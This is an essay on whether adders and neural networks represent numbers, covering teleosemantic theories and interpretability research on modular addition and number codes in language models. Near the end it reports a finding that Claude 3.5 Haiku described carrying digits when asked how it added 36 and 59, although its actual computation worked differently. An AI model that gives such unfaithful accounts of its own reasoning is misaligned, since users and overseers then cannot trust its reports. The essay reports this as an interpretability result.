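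The redescription has to match the device's intermediate states as well as its outputs, because the table of 256 sums is true of every perfect four-bit adder, however it works. It also has to stay accurate while the device runs normally. It can fail to do so, as with some of Zhechev and Walas's networks, which lost correct answers when they ran for longer than in training. Predicting which answers will disappear, and when, requires following the values of individual cells, because the statement "it adds and holds the answer" doesn't contain that information.

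This looks like the kind of approximate description Smolensky had in mind. The cells in these networks were still following the same update rule when the answers disappeared, whereas a chip that overheats stops adding because its parts behave differently.

Fodor and Pylyshyn can't dismiss a network's units as mere implementation when the network has no exact symbolic redescription. But that doesn't show that the network's patterns have original content, so Chalmers would still need his argument that a pattern's internal structure can make it represent something.

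### Explicit and tacit content

Even an exact redescription of a device in symbols may not contain a symbol for everything that is true of the device. In a 1983 essay on styles of mental representation, Dennett asked in what sense a pocket calculator contains the truths of arithmetic. Suppose it works out 6 × 7 by adding six 7s, and stores 14, 21, 28 and 35 along the way. Dennett counts these stored numerals as explicit representations because they are physical items in a place where the machine uses them and belong to a system of signs that has an interpretation.

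The calculator stores no statement that 6 × 7 = 42, and it doesn't look up a rule for multiplication. Its engineers knew the rules and arranged the parts so that the answers would conform to them. Dennett calls this kind of built-in ability tacit. He uses "implicit" for whatever follows logically from something the system stores explicitly. The truths of arithmetic aren't implicit in the calculator, because it stores no statements for them to follow from.

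Dennett had earlier given a similar example about chess. A designer of chess programs told him that a rival's program thinks it should get its queen out early. This description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But the program contained no instruction to get the queen out early. The habit resulted from many other instructions working together.

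Dennett's two examples show that conventional machines, like neural networks, can have abilities and habits that aren't written out in any single part. The chip's rule for carrying is in its wiring, and a trained network's method is in its weights. A calculator that looks up answers in a table is the exception, since it stores 2 + 3 = 5 as an explicit entry.

Dennett's distinction also raises a difficulty for Chalmers. The stored 14 is an item that the calculator holds and uses, while the chess program's habit with its queen is only a general fact about how it plays. Chalmers needs distributed patterns to be like the stored 14, because a habit with no particular vehicle has no internal structure that could give it content. In the difference half-adder, the pattern (*u*, *v*, *w*) seems to meet this condition, since the output weights combine its parts to produce the carry. In a large network,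 it is less clear what counts as a single item, or whether individual units already have contents of their own.

### Whether single units have content

Chalmers assumes that the single units in a distributed network carry no content. Researchers long had evidence that these units were at least hard to interpret. The AI company Anthropic (2023) reported that many neurons (the hidden units of large networks) respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

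In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread such cases. He treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, as two separate poles. He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Between 2% and 4% are not yet understood.

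Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures arise because neurons start responding to additional, related features during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now believes that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

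He presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

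Other work from November gives the hypothesis some support. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a more technical study that Cammarata co-wrote, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced what activates each neuron in a different Qwen model and how later neurons use its output. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some had mixed functions.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, studied what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire, and tested their ideas by switching neurons off. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still be useful in unrelated contexts. For example, one neuron promotes the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking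 program, and in text about the writer of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

If these findings hold up, Chalmers's assumption is wrong about many neurons in language models, at least in the sense that each of these neurons has an identifiable function. His distinction between symbolic and subsymbolic systems would still hold, but it would class much of a language model as symbolic, along with networks that have one unit per concept.

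His exchange test would give the same result. Exchanging two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. If one unit stood for elephants and the other for dogs, nothing in the units themselves would connect them with those animals, just as nothing in the atom ELEPHANT connects it with elephants. The networks would then lose the advantage Chalmers thought they had over symbolic programs.

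But Shone and Dunlap's result about facts suggests that many representations are still patterns over large numbers of neurons, although the parts of these patterns have contents too. This is closer to Smolensky's theory, in which each unit stands for a fine-grained feature, than to Chalmers's version, in which the units stand for nothing. It also supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's remark about slicing representations thinner.

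The patterns may involve more neurons as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each piece of text to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In each of four model families, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

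None of this shows that a language model has an exact symbolic redescription. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons and used them to simulate how the neurons behave when strongly active. When the neurons were switched off, the simulations made up for 73% of the damage that such a method could repair. These approximations are impressive, but Smolensky never denied that good approximations were possible. Small networks trained only to add could turn out to have exact redescriptions even if language models don't.

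## The view that design, training and use decide what is represented

If someone keys in 4 + 5 and a calculator shows 8, it has made a mistake. We couldn't learn this from a complete list of its gates or weights, which would only show that the device gives 8 for those inputs. To call the 8 wrong, we have to think the calculator was supposed to do something else. This idea is the basis of content in teleological, or teleosemantic, theories. On these theories, what a state represents depends on what it is for, which depends on how it came to be there. The two adders came about in very different ways, so under such theories they might differ in content even if their parts worked alike.

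### One state with several causes

A sensor under a calculator's 5 key switches on an internal state when a finger presses the key. A drop of coffee across the contacts switches it on too. On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it, so this one represents a finger or coffee and is correct in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who mistakes blowing crumpled paper for a cat. Because the paper caused a "cat" thought, the theory implies that "cat" thoughts are partly about paper, and the same reasoning makes every mistake correct. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory produces contents with an "or" in them.

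A further difficulty is that the state has a chain of causes. The finger closes a contact, the contact raises a voltage, and the voltage switches on the state. Landau and Keren note that when a dog causes a brain state, the reflected light and the image on the retina are causes too, and it is unclear why the state should be about one of these rather than another.

On a teleological theory, the state represents a key press because registering key presses is the sensor's function. If spilled coffee triggers the state, the state is wrong, even if coffee triggers it more often than fingers do. If the state instead represented its most common cause, it would represent coffee in that case.

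### Functions that nobody intended

The sensor gets its function from an engineer. If every function came from somebody's intentions, these theories could explain only content borrowed from those intentions, so their defenders look for functions that nobody intended, and most appeal to selection. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin because, roughly, natural selection favoured glands that did so. A gland that secretes none still has that function, which is why we can call it damaged.

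Dretske's later work applied this to signs. In his sense, one thing indicates another if, under local conditions, the first never occurs without the second. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor, but would stop doing so if squirrels started ringing doorbells. A state represents something if evolution or learning gave it control over behaviour because it indicated that thing. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes an animal that learns to reach to the right when a light comes on, because the light has indicated a peanut on that side. If the light later comes on without a peanut there, the animal's inner state is wrong, because its function is still to indicate a peanut.

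Dretske saw that a function may not pick out a single content. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free mud they need. A bar magnet held nearby can make the bacteria swim up and die. Either their magnets have misrepresented where the mud is, or they have correctly represented the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both indicating the mud and indicating the field, since the bacteria found the mud by following the field. The unit *q* in the counting half-adder is ambiguous in a similar way. It is 1 when there is a carry and also when both inputs are 1, and in a half-adder these always happen together. In a longer adder, there can be a carry without both inputs being 1, because a column with a single 1 also produces a carry if it receives one from the right.

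On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends instead on whatever uses it. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Snapping helped its ancestors only when the thing was food, so on this theory the frog's visual state represents food. In the counting half-adder, the output unit that computes *p* − 2*q* uses *q*, and it gets the digit right only if *q* is 1 exactly when the inputs add up to two. Shea thinks brains don't divide so neatly into parts that produce a state and parts that use it. Zhechev and Walas's networks don't either, because every cell both responds to its neighbours and affects them.

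Millikan's theory also has surprising results when a state responds to one thing but is useful because of another. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, some of which inherit a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy red and climb a hill every morning to see it, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the state represents the absence of predators, even though these kimu would run into a crowd of predators to reach a red flag.

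### Tasks at which a system can succeed or fail

For Shea, content is meant to explain why a system succeeds or fails, so the system must have a task. A rat finds food in a maze because it correctly represents where it is and where the food is, and when it fails, misrepresentation explains the failure. An output is one of a system's "task functions" if the system produces it robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different relevant conditions, and if the output has the right background. That background can be evolution, learning from feedback, a contribution to an organism's survival, or deliberate design.

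An inner state represents something if the relation between the two explains how the system performs its task. The simplest such relation is correlation, in which one fact *F* changes the probability of another fact *G*, so that P(*G* | *F*) ≠ P(*G*). A calculator's state can correlate with the user having keyed in 5, or with there being five of something. Most correlations don't explain a system's success, so they don't make its states represent anything.

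One of Shea's examples is a machine that subtracts. It moves along a line and stops at a charger. One internal level, *r*, varies with the machine's distance from the start, another, *t*, corresponds to the position of the charger, and the motor responds to the difference, δ = *t* − *r*. If reaching the charger has kept the machine running, reaching it is a task function. When the machine arrives, we can explain its success by saying that *r* and δ were correct. If noise disturbs *r* and the machine stops somewhere else, *r* has misrepresented the machine's position. Dretske complained in 1986 that a calculator's symbols matter only to its users, but the result of this subtraction matters to the machine, because it will run out of power if the result is wrong.

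Calling something a representation doesn't always explain more than listing the causes. A rifle's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and Shea thinks that saying the pin represents the pull adds nothing to that explanation. But he does regard the cogs in Charles Babbage's difference engine, a mechanical calculator, as representations of numbers.

### What programming and training each supply

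The chip's function is to add because people designed it to add. Shea's account includes functions that come from design, but he says they can't explain original content, because they depend on what the designers had in mind. A programmer can also give content to a state more directly, by deciding what the entries in a database stand for.

The trained network has the same task for the additional reason that feedback on example sums set its weights. An untrained network gives few correct answers to reinforce, so each adjustment mostly makes wrong answers slightly less wrong. This still fits Shea's account, which counts learning from near misses and from bad results. So both adders have the function of giving sums, and "5" on either display stands for five. But if the network gets its function from learning, its content might be original, while the chip's is borrowed.

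Training on bare sums doesn't seem enough to give a network content of its own. Suppose a second team wants a network that computes *a* + *b* + 1, and swaps the signals that stand for 0 and 1. Its training examples are physically identical to the first team's examples of ordinary addition. If both teams start with the same random weights, they make the same adjustments and end up with the same network. Only the teams' intentions make one network an adder and the other an adder that adds an extra 1. So the content at the trained network's keys and display is borrowed too.

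Feedback from the world can give a device's signals a meaning that doesn't depend on how people label them. A robot might walk *a* steps from its charger, rest, walk another *b* steps, and have to add the two numbers to get back. The weights of its neural network change until it reliably reaches the charger. If its answer is one step too many, it misses, because the connections to its legs determine how many steps each signal produces. A conventional program that adjusted its own settings by trial and error could pass the same test, so original content seems to depend on where the feedback comes from, not on whether the device is a neural network.

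A similar issue arises for language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, argues that a model's states can be about the world without people interpreting them. The states must carry information about the world, and a history of selection must have given them that function. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say the information can be indirect, since people also learn about quarks from books. Their main example of selection is fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot's answers more accurate. Fine-tuning favours states that help the model give true answers, and which answers are true depends on the world.

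Models that have learned only to predict text are a harder case. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) asks whether their functions concern anything beyond the next word. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that, in tightly constrained domains, learning to predict may be enough for a model to represent something beyond text. Networks that have learned only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the board and affect their predictions. Arithmetic is similar because tracking a carry helps a model predict the next digit. Ordinary text may also do more than a table of sums to fix what numerals mean, because it includes sentences that use numbers to count things, such as six eggs in a box.

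Training makes a clearer difference to a network's inner states. It measures error only at the output, but it adjusts every weight that affects the output, so it preserves whatever inner states help reduce that error. Training can therefore produce *u*, the unit in the difference half-adder that detects when *a* exceeds *b*, without anyone intending it. On Shea's account, *u* can represent that *a* exceeds *b* because its correlation with that fact helps explain how the network gets its answers. For the same reason, *q* represents the carry in both the hand-designed half-adder and the trained copy. The spare unit represents nothing because no output depends on it.

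Inner states that nobody foresaw can have content in conventional programs too. When compiled code multiplies a price by 8 on the way to multiplying it by 10, the intermediate result helps explain why the answer is right. The choice of labels still matters for both devices. For the team that wanted *a* + *b* + 1, *q* is 1 when both input digits are 0, so it marks the absence of a carry. Some contents may not match any human idea. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that language models, which have "alien" training histories, may have partly or wholly alien contents.

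### When an 8 is a mistake

Suppose a misprint in the training examples gives 4 + 5 as 8, and the network learns it. The trainers wanted an adder, so the answer is wrong by their design. But training selected this answer, so the network is also doing what it was trained to do. Shea allows functions to conflict in this way, as when someone uses a glow-worm as a switch to turn on the heating after dark. Whether the 8 is an error then depends on which function we mean. If a chip gives 8 because of a faulty gate, the answer is an error, because only the chip's design is relevant.

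The same question arises for Zhechev and Walas's networks, some of which lost correct answers when they ran for longer than in training. Anyone who wanted a stable adder would call the later answers errors. If the networks' functions come from training alone, it is less clear that these are errors, because training did not select the networks for holding an answer that long.

A network can have the function of getting sums right even when they were not in its training data. Shea borrows an example from Millikan about honeybees, whose dances show other bees which way to fly for nectar. Even if no bee has ever danced at exactly 42.5° to the vertical, such a dance would have the function of sending bees off at 42.5° to the sun, because evolution selected a general relation between dances and directions. Similarly, a network that has learned to carry can have the function of adding new pairs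 correctly. If it has memorised its examples instead, there is no general relation to extend to new pairs. The learned method offers a partial answer to Kripke's sceptic because it supplies a standard for sums nobody has tried, but this works only if we can say which method training selected.

### Calculators made by accident

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. For a simpler case, suppose an earthquake in a workshop throws components together into an exact working copy of the four-bit chip. Nobody designed or trained the copy, so on a teleological theory its states represent nothing. If a gate then melts and the copy gives 8 for 4 + 5, it hasn't made an error on that theory. Cummins would say the copy represented numbers from the start, because it added.

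Shea accepts that accidental systems have no content at first, but thinks they can soon acquire some. He imagines two accidental monkeys, one that reaches for grapes and one that always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, neither gets anything right or wrong. Once reaching for grapes has fed the first monkey and shaped its habits, it has a task at which it can succeed or fail. According to theories that rely only on evolution, it would have no content even after a lifetime of learning.

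The accidental chip can't acquire a function as the monkey does, because it doesn't learn. Shea's definition also counts survival as a source of functions only for organisms, although the machine in his own example gets its function by keeping itself charged. The chip could therefore add for a century without acquiring a function of its own. If somebody found it and kept it for doing sums, it would gain a function from use, as Dennett's vending machine did in Panama, but its content would derive from its users. The same would be true of an accidental neural network with fixed weights.

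This result may seem strange, since the accidental chip does everything the original does. Shea grants that we could predict a duplicate's behaviour just as well. If we describe it as adding, we can expect it to give 5 for 2 + 3 from the first moment. The history provides a standard by which 8 is the wrong answer to 4 + 5. We need that standard to repair the chip, but not to understand how it reaches its answers.

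People often train a network once and then copy its weights to many other machines. Nobody trained the copies, but they have those weights because the weights worked in the original. Shea allows functions to belong to a lineage, such as a species, as well as to an individual, and a series of copies looks like a lineage. If it is one, a copy shares the original's functions, whereas a network whose weights matched by chance would have none.

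### Salay's objections

If two identical devices can differ in content, content doesn't seem to affect what a device does. Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, makes a related objection to Shea's theory. Salay thinks it offers a careful method for deciding when to describe inner states as representations, but doesn't show that the states themselves contain content. We can explain why bears eat a great deal in autumn by saying that they will hibernate, but changes in temperature and light cause the eating, not a plan to hibernate. Similarly, we can explain a trained image classifier's answer by saying that it has learned what a dog is, but the picture and the arithmetic performed on it produce the answer.

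Salay also argues that robustness is the wrong test of whether something has a purpose. If two classifiers differ only in that one was trained on noisier pictures and is therefore more robust, it is implausible that only that one pursues a goal. People can also pursue goals without doing so robustly. For example, if Fred gets up to fetch some cake but stubs his toe and no longer wants it, he was still pursuing the goal of getting cake when he got up.

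These examples would damage Shea's view more if he required only robustness, but he also requires design or a history of stabilisation. In his accidental machines, that history separates success from failure. Salay sets stabilisation aside in a footnote. Shea also does not claim that everything with a task function acts on purpose.

The point about causes is harder to answer. The inputs and weights make *q* go to 1, and the rest of the network would respond in the same way if *q* had no history. Shea agrees that a purely causal account is always available in principle, and claims only that content explains success and failure better. Salay replies that Shea makes his case too easy by comparing content with step-by-step causal descriptions, when other theories describe large patterns of behaviour without mentioning content. For calculators, Egan's mathematical description is one such alternative.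 It explains how both adders reach their answers without referring to their origins, though it needs some of their history to explain why an answer is a fault.

### Networks that look alike inside

If a network's history helps determine what it represents, then finding the same structure in two networks doesn't show that they represent the same things. Landau and Keren defend this conclusion against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the internal states of AI models grow more alike as the models improve, because the models are all approximating the same reality. To compare two models, researchers give both the same inputs, measure how similar each model's internal states are for every pair of inputs, and check whether the two sets of similarities match.

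The half-adders show that this measure has little to do with the answers a network gives. The counting network's hidden values are the same for 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, but the difference network's are as far apart as those for 0 + 0 and 0 + 1. The two networks give the same answers but have different internal geometries. Conversely, the two teams that use opposite signals for 0 and 1 have networks with identical geometries, but on a teleological theory one network's outputs represent *a* + *b* and the other's represent *a* + *b* + 1.

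Landau and Keren argue that these comparisons face the disjunction problem, because measuring patterns of similarity can't separate what a state represents from errors or from other things that happen to vary with it. Some of the similarity may also be accidental. They cite a 2026 paper in which Gröger and colleagues prove that chance matches become more common as models grow. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained. Landau and Keren want researchers to identify the particular states that carry content, trace what those states cause, and show how they contribute to success or failure at a task. That should be easier in a small network that only adds than in a language model.

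## What has been found inside neural networks that add

Researchers have worked out in detail how some small trained networks add, and most of these networks don't carry. A ripple-carry adder adds 3 and 5 as the binary numbers 011 and 101, working from right to left.

| | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry from the right | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
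| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three columns adds up to two, so each sends a carry to the left on a separate wire. The last carry becomes the leading digit of 1000, which is eight in binary.

A designer can make a neural network carry just as exactly. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) sets out a counter made of two ReLU units. A version that counts in tens looks like this:

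*X*′ = ReLU(*X* + *U* − 10*E*)

*E*′ = ReLU(*X* + *U* − 10*E* − 9)

*U* is 1 when there is something to count and 0 otherwise, and a prime marks a value one step later. When the count goes from nine to ten, *X*′ is 10 and *E*′ is 1. At the next step the term 10*E* removes the ten, so *E* is a carry. Every value is a whole number, so no error builds up however long the counter runs. Training, however, has mostly produced a different method.

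### Adding angles

The networks that researchers understand best add modulo some number *p*, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by *p*. For example, 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7, because dividing 8 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. The eight-bit adder also works this way, with 256 in place of 7.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to work out how a trained network does modular addition. The small transformers it studied turned addition into rotation about a circle. For addition modulo 7, the circle has seven equal steps of 360/7 = 51.43 degrees, so 3 becomes 154.29 degrees and 5 becomes 257.14 degrees. Their sum is 411.43 degrees, a full turn plus 51.43 degrees, which is the angle for 1.

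The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. Researchers call such a pair a Fourier feature. Two identities from school trigonometry lead from the points for the two numbers to the point for their sum:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

For 3 + 5, the first line gives (−0.90 × −0.22) − (0.43 × −0.97) = 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.43 degrees.

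The network then gives every possible answer a score, cos(*A* + *B* − *C*), where *C* is the angle for that answer. The right answer gets the highest possible score, 1, but the answers 0 and 2 still score 0.62. Networks separate the right answer more clearly by using several circles at once, with steps of different sizes. The next table adds up the scores for 3 + 5 on three circles.

| Possible answer | Steps of 51.43° | Steps of 102.86° | Steps of 154.29° | Total |
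|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

On each circle, a different pair of wrong answers scores 0.62, so the right answer ends up 3.5 ahead.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this method as representing numbers by rotations. That description meets Baker and colleagues' strictest standard, because the network uses the rotations to get its answers. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by analysing the network's weights and by deleting particular frequencies (particular circles) from its states.

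### How a hidden layer multiplies cosines

The identities require the network to multiply cosines and sines, but a hidden unit only adds up its weighted inputs and applies a nonlinearity. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a network with a single hidden layer can still multiply them. The network has 512 hidden units and adds modulo 23. After training, each unit's 23 input weights, one for each number, follow a cosine wave. A unit's total is therefore roughly cos *A* + cos *B*, with both waves shifted by the same amount.

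The products come from the nonlinearity. Squaring cos *A* + cos *B* gives 2 cos *A* cos *B* along with two other terms. ReLU doesn't square its input, but its bend has a similar effect. When He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in a trained network with squaring or absolute values, the network still got every sum right. When they used cubes or removed the nonlinearity, it got about 4% right, roughly what guessing would give.

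A single unit still gives a poor answer, because its output mixes the useful term with others that depend on how far its own wave is shifted. But the shifts of units with the same frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so most of the unwanted terms cancel when the network adds up their outputs. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. They also calculated what remains in an idealised network that squares its totals. The score for each possible answer is proportional to a sum of these amounts:

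- −1 for every answer
- *p*/2 if the answer is right
- *p*/4 if it is twice the first number (modulo *p*)
- *p*/4 if it is twice the second number (modulo *p*)

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the network gives the right answer, 1, a score of 2.5. The answers 6 and 3 score 0.75 because the network also partly computes 3 + 3 and 5 + 5, which equal 6 and 3 modulo 7. The other answers score −1.

Each unit starts with a random mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. The frequency that starts out strongest, and with its input and output waves best aligned, outgrows the others and becomes the one the unit uses.

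A network can also contain both a memorised table and the circular method. When researchers train a network on only some of the pairs, it often memorises them first and gets the remaining pairs right much later, a delay known as grokking. He and colleagues trained one network on three quarters of the pairs. While it was memorising them, it also got training pairs right in reverse order, such as 5 + 3 after seeing 3 + 5, but failed on pairs it had not seen in either order.

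Nanda and colleagues found that such networks change more gradually inside than their answers do. The circular method grows stronger before the memorised part fades. Someone who looked inside the network during this period to see whether it would add new numbers correctly would find both a stored table and a general method.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues argued that networks can learn at least two algorithms for modular addition. One, which they called the clock, adds the angles that represent the two numbers. Another, the pizza, finds the midpoint between the points that represent them.

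The sums 3 + 5, 0 + 1, 4 + 4 and 2 + 6 all equal 1 modulo 7. On the circle for 7, the midpoints of these four pairs lie on one straight line through the centre. The midpoint of 3 and 5 is in the direction of 4, and the midpoint of 0 and 1 is in the opposite direction. Each answer has its own line, like the cuts in a pizza, so the network can get the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

The lines meet at the centre, so the pizza method works badly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. For example, the midpoint of 2 and 6 is only 0.22 from the centre of a circle with radius 1. Using several circles also helps with this problem, because 2 and 6 are close together on the circle with steps of 102.86 degrees, and their midpoint there is 0.90 from the centre.

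The method a network learned seemed to depend on its attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. Zhong's team associated adjustable attention with the clock method and fixed attention with the pizza method, and found that one network could use both. If they were right, two networks trained on the same sums could differ inside as much as the two half-adders do. On Cummins's account, their intermediate states would then have different contents.

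Two papers from 2025, by largely the same researchers, dispute this. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both methods are versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows that a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

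A trained network uses a looser method, in which each group of units with the same frequency favours answers that are neighbours on its circle. Together, the groups single out one answer. The number of circles the network needs grows only logarithmically with *p*.

McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. The comparison is fair, but it makes the dispute partly about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. A loose enough description would also cover both half-adders, even though their hidden units do different jobs.

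Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that networks of the kind Zhong's team studied don't learn the clock. They trained hundreds of networks of four designs to add modulo 59, and examined each group of units with the same frequency. The units' inputs formed the flat disc that the pizza method predicts, both in the networks with fixed attention and in those with adjustable attention. The same was true of a network that Zhong's team had published as an example of a clock. Two coordinates accounted for more than 99% of the variation among the units in a group.

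The only design that differed receives the codes for the two numbers side by side, without adding them, and its units keep a separate point for each number. Adding the coordinates of the two points still produces the pizza's disc.

The clock may still occur in other kinds of network. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained an image-generating model to add letters. A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model had to draw the letter for the sum of two others modulo 23. In its attention step, the model multiplies quantities that depend on the letters. As in the clock, products such as cos *A* sin *B* were already dominant before the next nonlinearity, in the combinations that the two identities require.

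### Variables and multiplication

A neural network can use the same circuit to add numbers written in a problem and numbers assigned to variables. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small transformer on problems such as *c* = 1, *f* = 17, *a* = 42, *f* + 19 = ?, with addition modulo 59. The attention layers retrieve the number assigned to *f*, and a hidden layer adds it to 19. The network uses the same hidden layer when the problem contains only numbers. When tested alone on every pair of numbers, this part of the network got 99.94% of the sums right.

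Exoo and colleagues had also left about 30% of the number pairs out of the training problems, both as written numbers and as values of variables. The complete network got 99.4% of a test set of these omitted pairs right. The task with variables is very close to Dietrich's Lisp example, in which a machine looks up what `x` stands for before it adds.

A network trained to multiply can also use addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that multiplies modulo 113 by adding exponents. The idea is easier to see modulo 7, where every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. 3² = 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 3³ = 27 leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, a network can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 5. The answer is the remainder of 3⁵ = 243, which is 5, the same remainder that 2 × 6 = 12 leaves.

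Earlier researchers had looked for circles with the numbers in their usual order, so their work suggested that multiplication networks used a messier method. The circles appear when the numbers are arranged by exponent. These networks are therefore a trained counterpart to the adder that could be read as a multiplier, which was a problem for Cummins.

### Numbers in language models

Language models learn about numbers mostly from text, and many develop circular codes with periods of 2, 5 and 10. On a circle with ten steps, a number's position corresponds to its last digit. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued that language models place numbers on a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase. The position around the staircase repeats, so 36 can be directly below 46, while the height increases with the size of the number. According to the summary of this work in *Close enough* (Bolton,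 Tilaye and Day, 2026), the models construct the helix for *a* + *b* by manipulating the helices for *a* and *b*.

A repeating pattern is weak evidence of such a code. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every ordinary language model they examined. But they found the same periods in a simple count of how often each number appears in text, presumably because people favour round numbers.

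They then trained several networks on the same text and tested whether they could read a number's last digit from weighted sums of its code. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger repeating pattern than the transformer but did no better than guessing. By Baker and colleagues' middle standard, which requires information in a usable format, only the transformer represented the last digit.

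Fu's team also trained transformers on addition alone. The results depended on the tokens, the units of text that a model takes in, which here held up to three digits each. With numbers of up to nine digits, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, sometimes with a carry added. The transformers developed usable circular codes with both optimisers (procedures for adjusting the weights) that the team tried.

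When every number fitted into one token, training with one optimiser produced repeating patterns unrelated to remainders. With the other optimiser, the transformer learned to add new pairs of numbers from one set of random starting weights but never from another.

The base of the numerals also affected what the networks learned. Training on base-15 numerals led to codes for remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15, while training on base 16 produced no usable code of this kind. The circles in these networks therefore reflect the notation as well as the numbers, much as the wires in a chip reflect base 2.

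To add, a network needs a method as well as a way to represent numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2025) concluded that language models rely on many partial rules. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes this finding as several independent, flawed mechanisms that each help to promote the right answer. For example, one rule might favour answers in a certain range, and another those that end in 5.

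Anthropic reported something similar in 2025, when its researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the sum, while a parallel path worked out the last digit. An estimate in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 are enough to give 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That is a correct way to add 36 and 59, and the model had presumably seen many explanations like it. But like a misleading comment in a program, the explanation didn't describe the computation that produced the answer.

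### Months, days and hours

Language models also have circular codes for months and weekdays. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway around a circle of twelve.

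They showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from one question into another. When they copied from 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from questions about months into ordinary sums, it gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never answered with a month. Two questions with the answer March could produce different numbers, 3 and 15, depending on whether the sum had gone past December.

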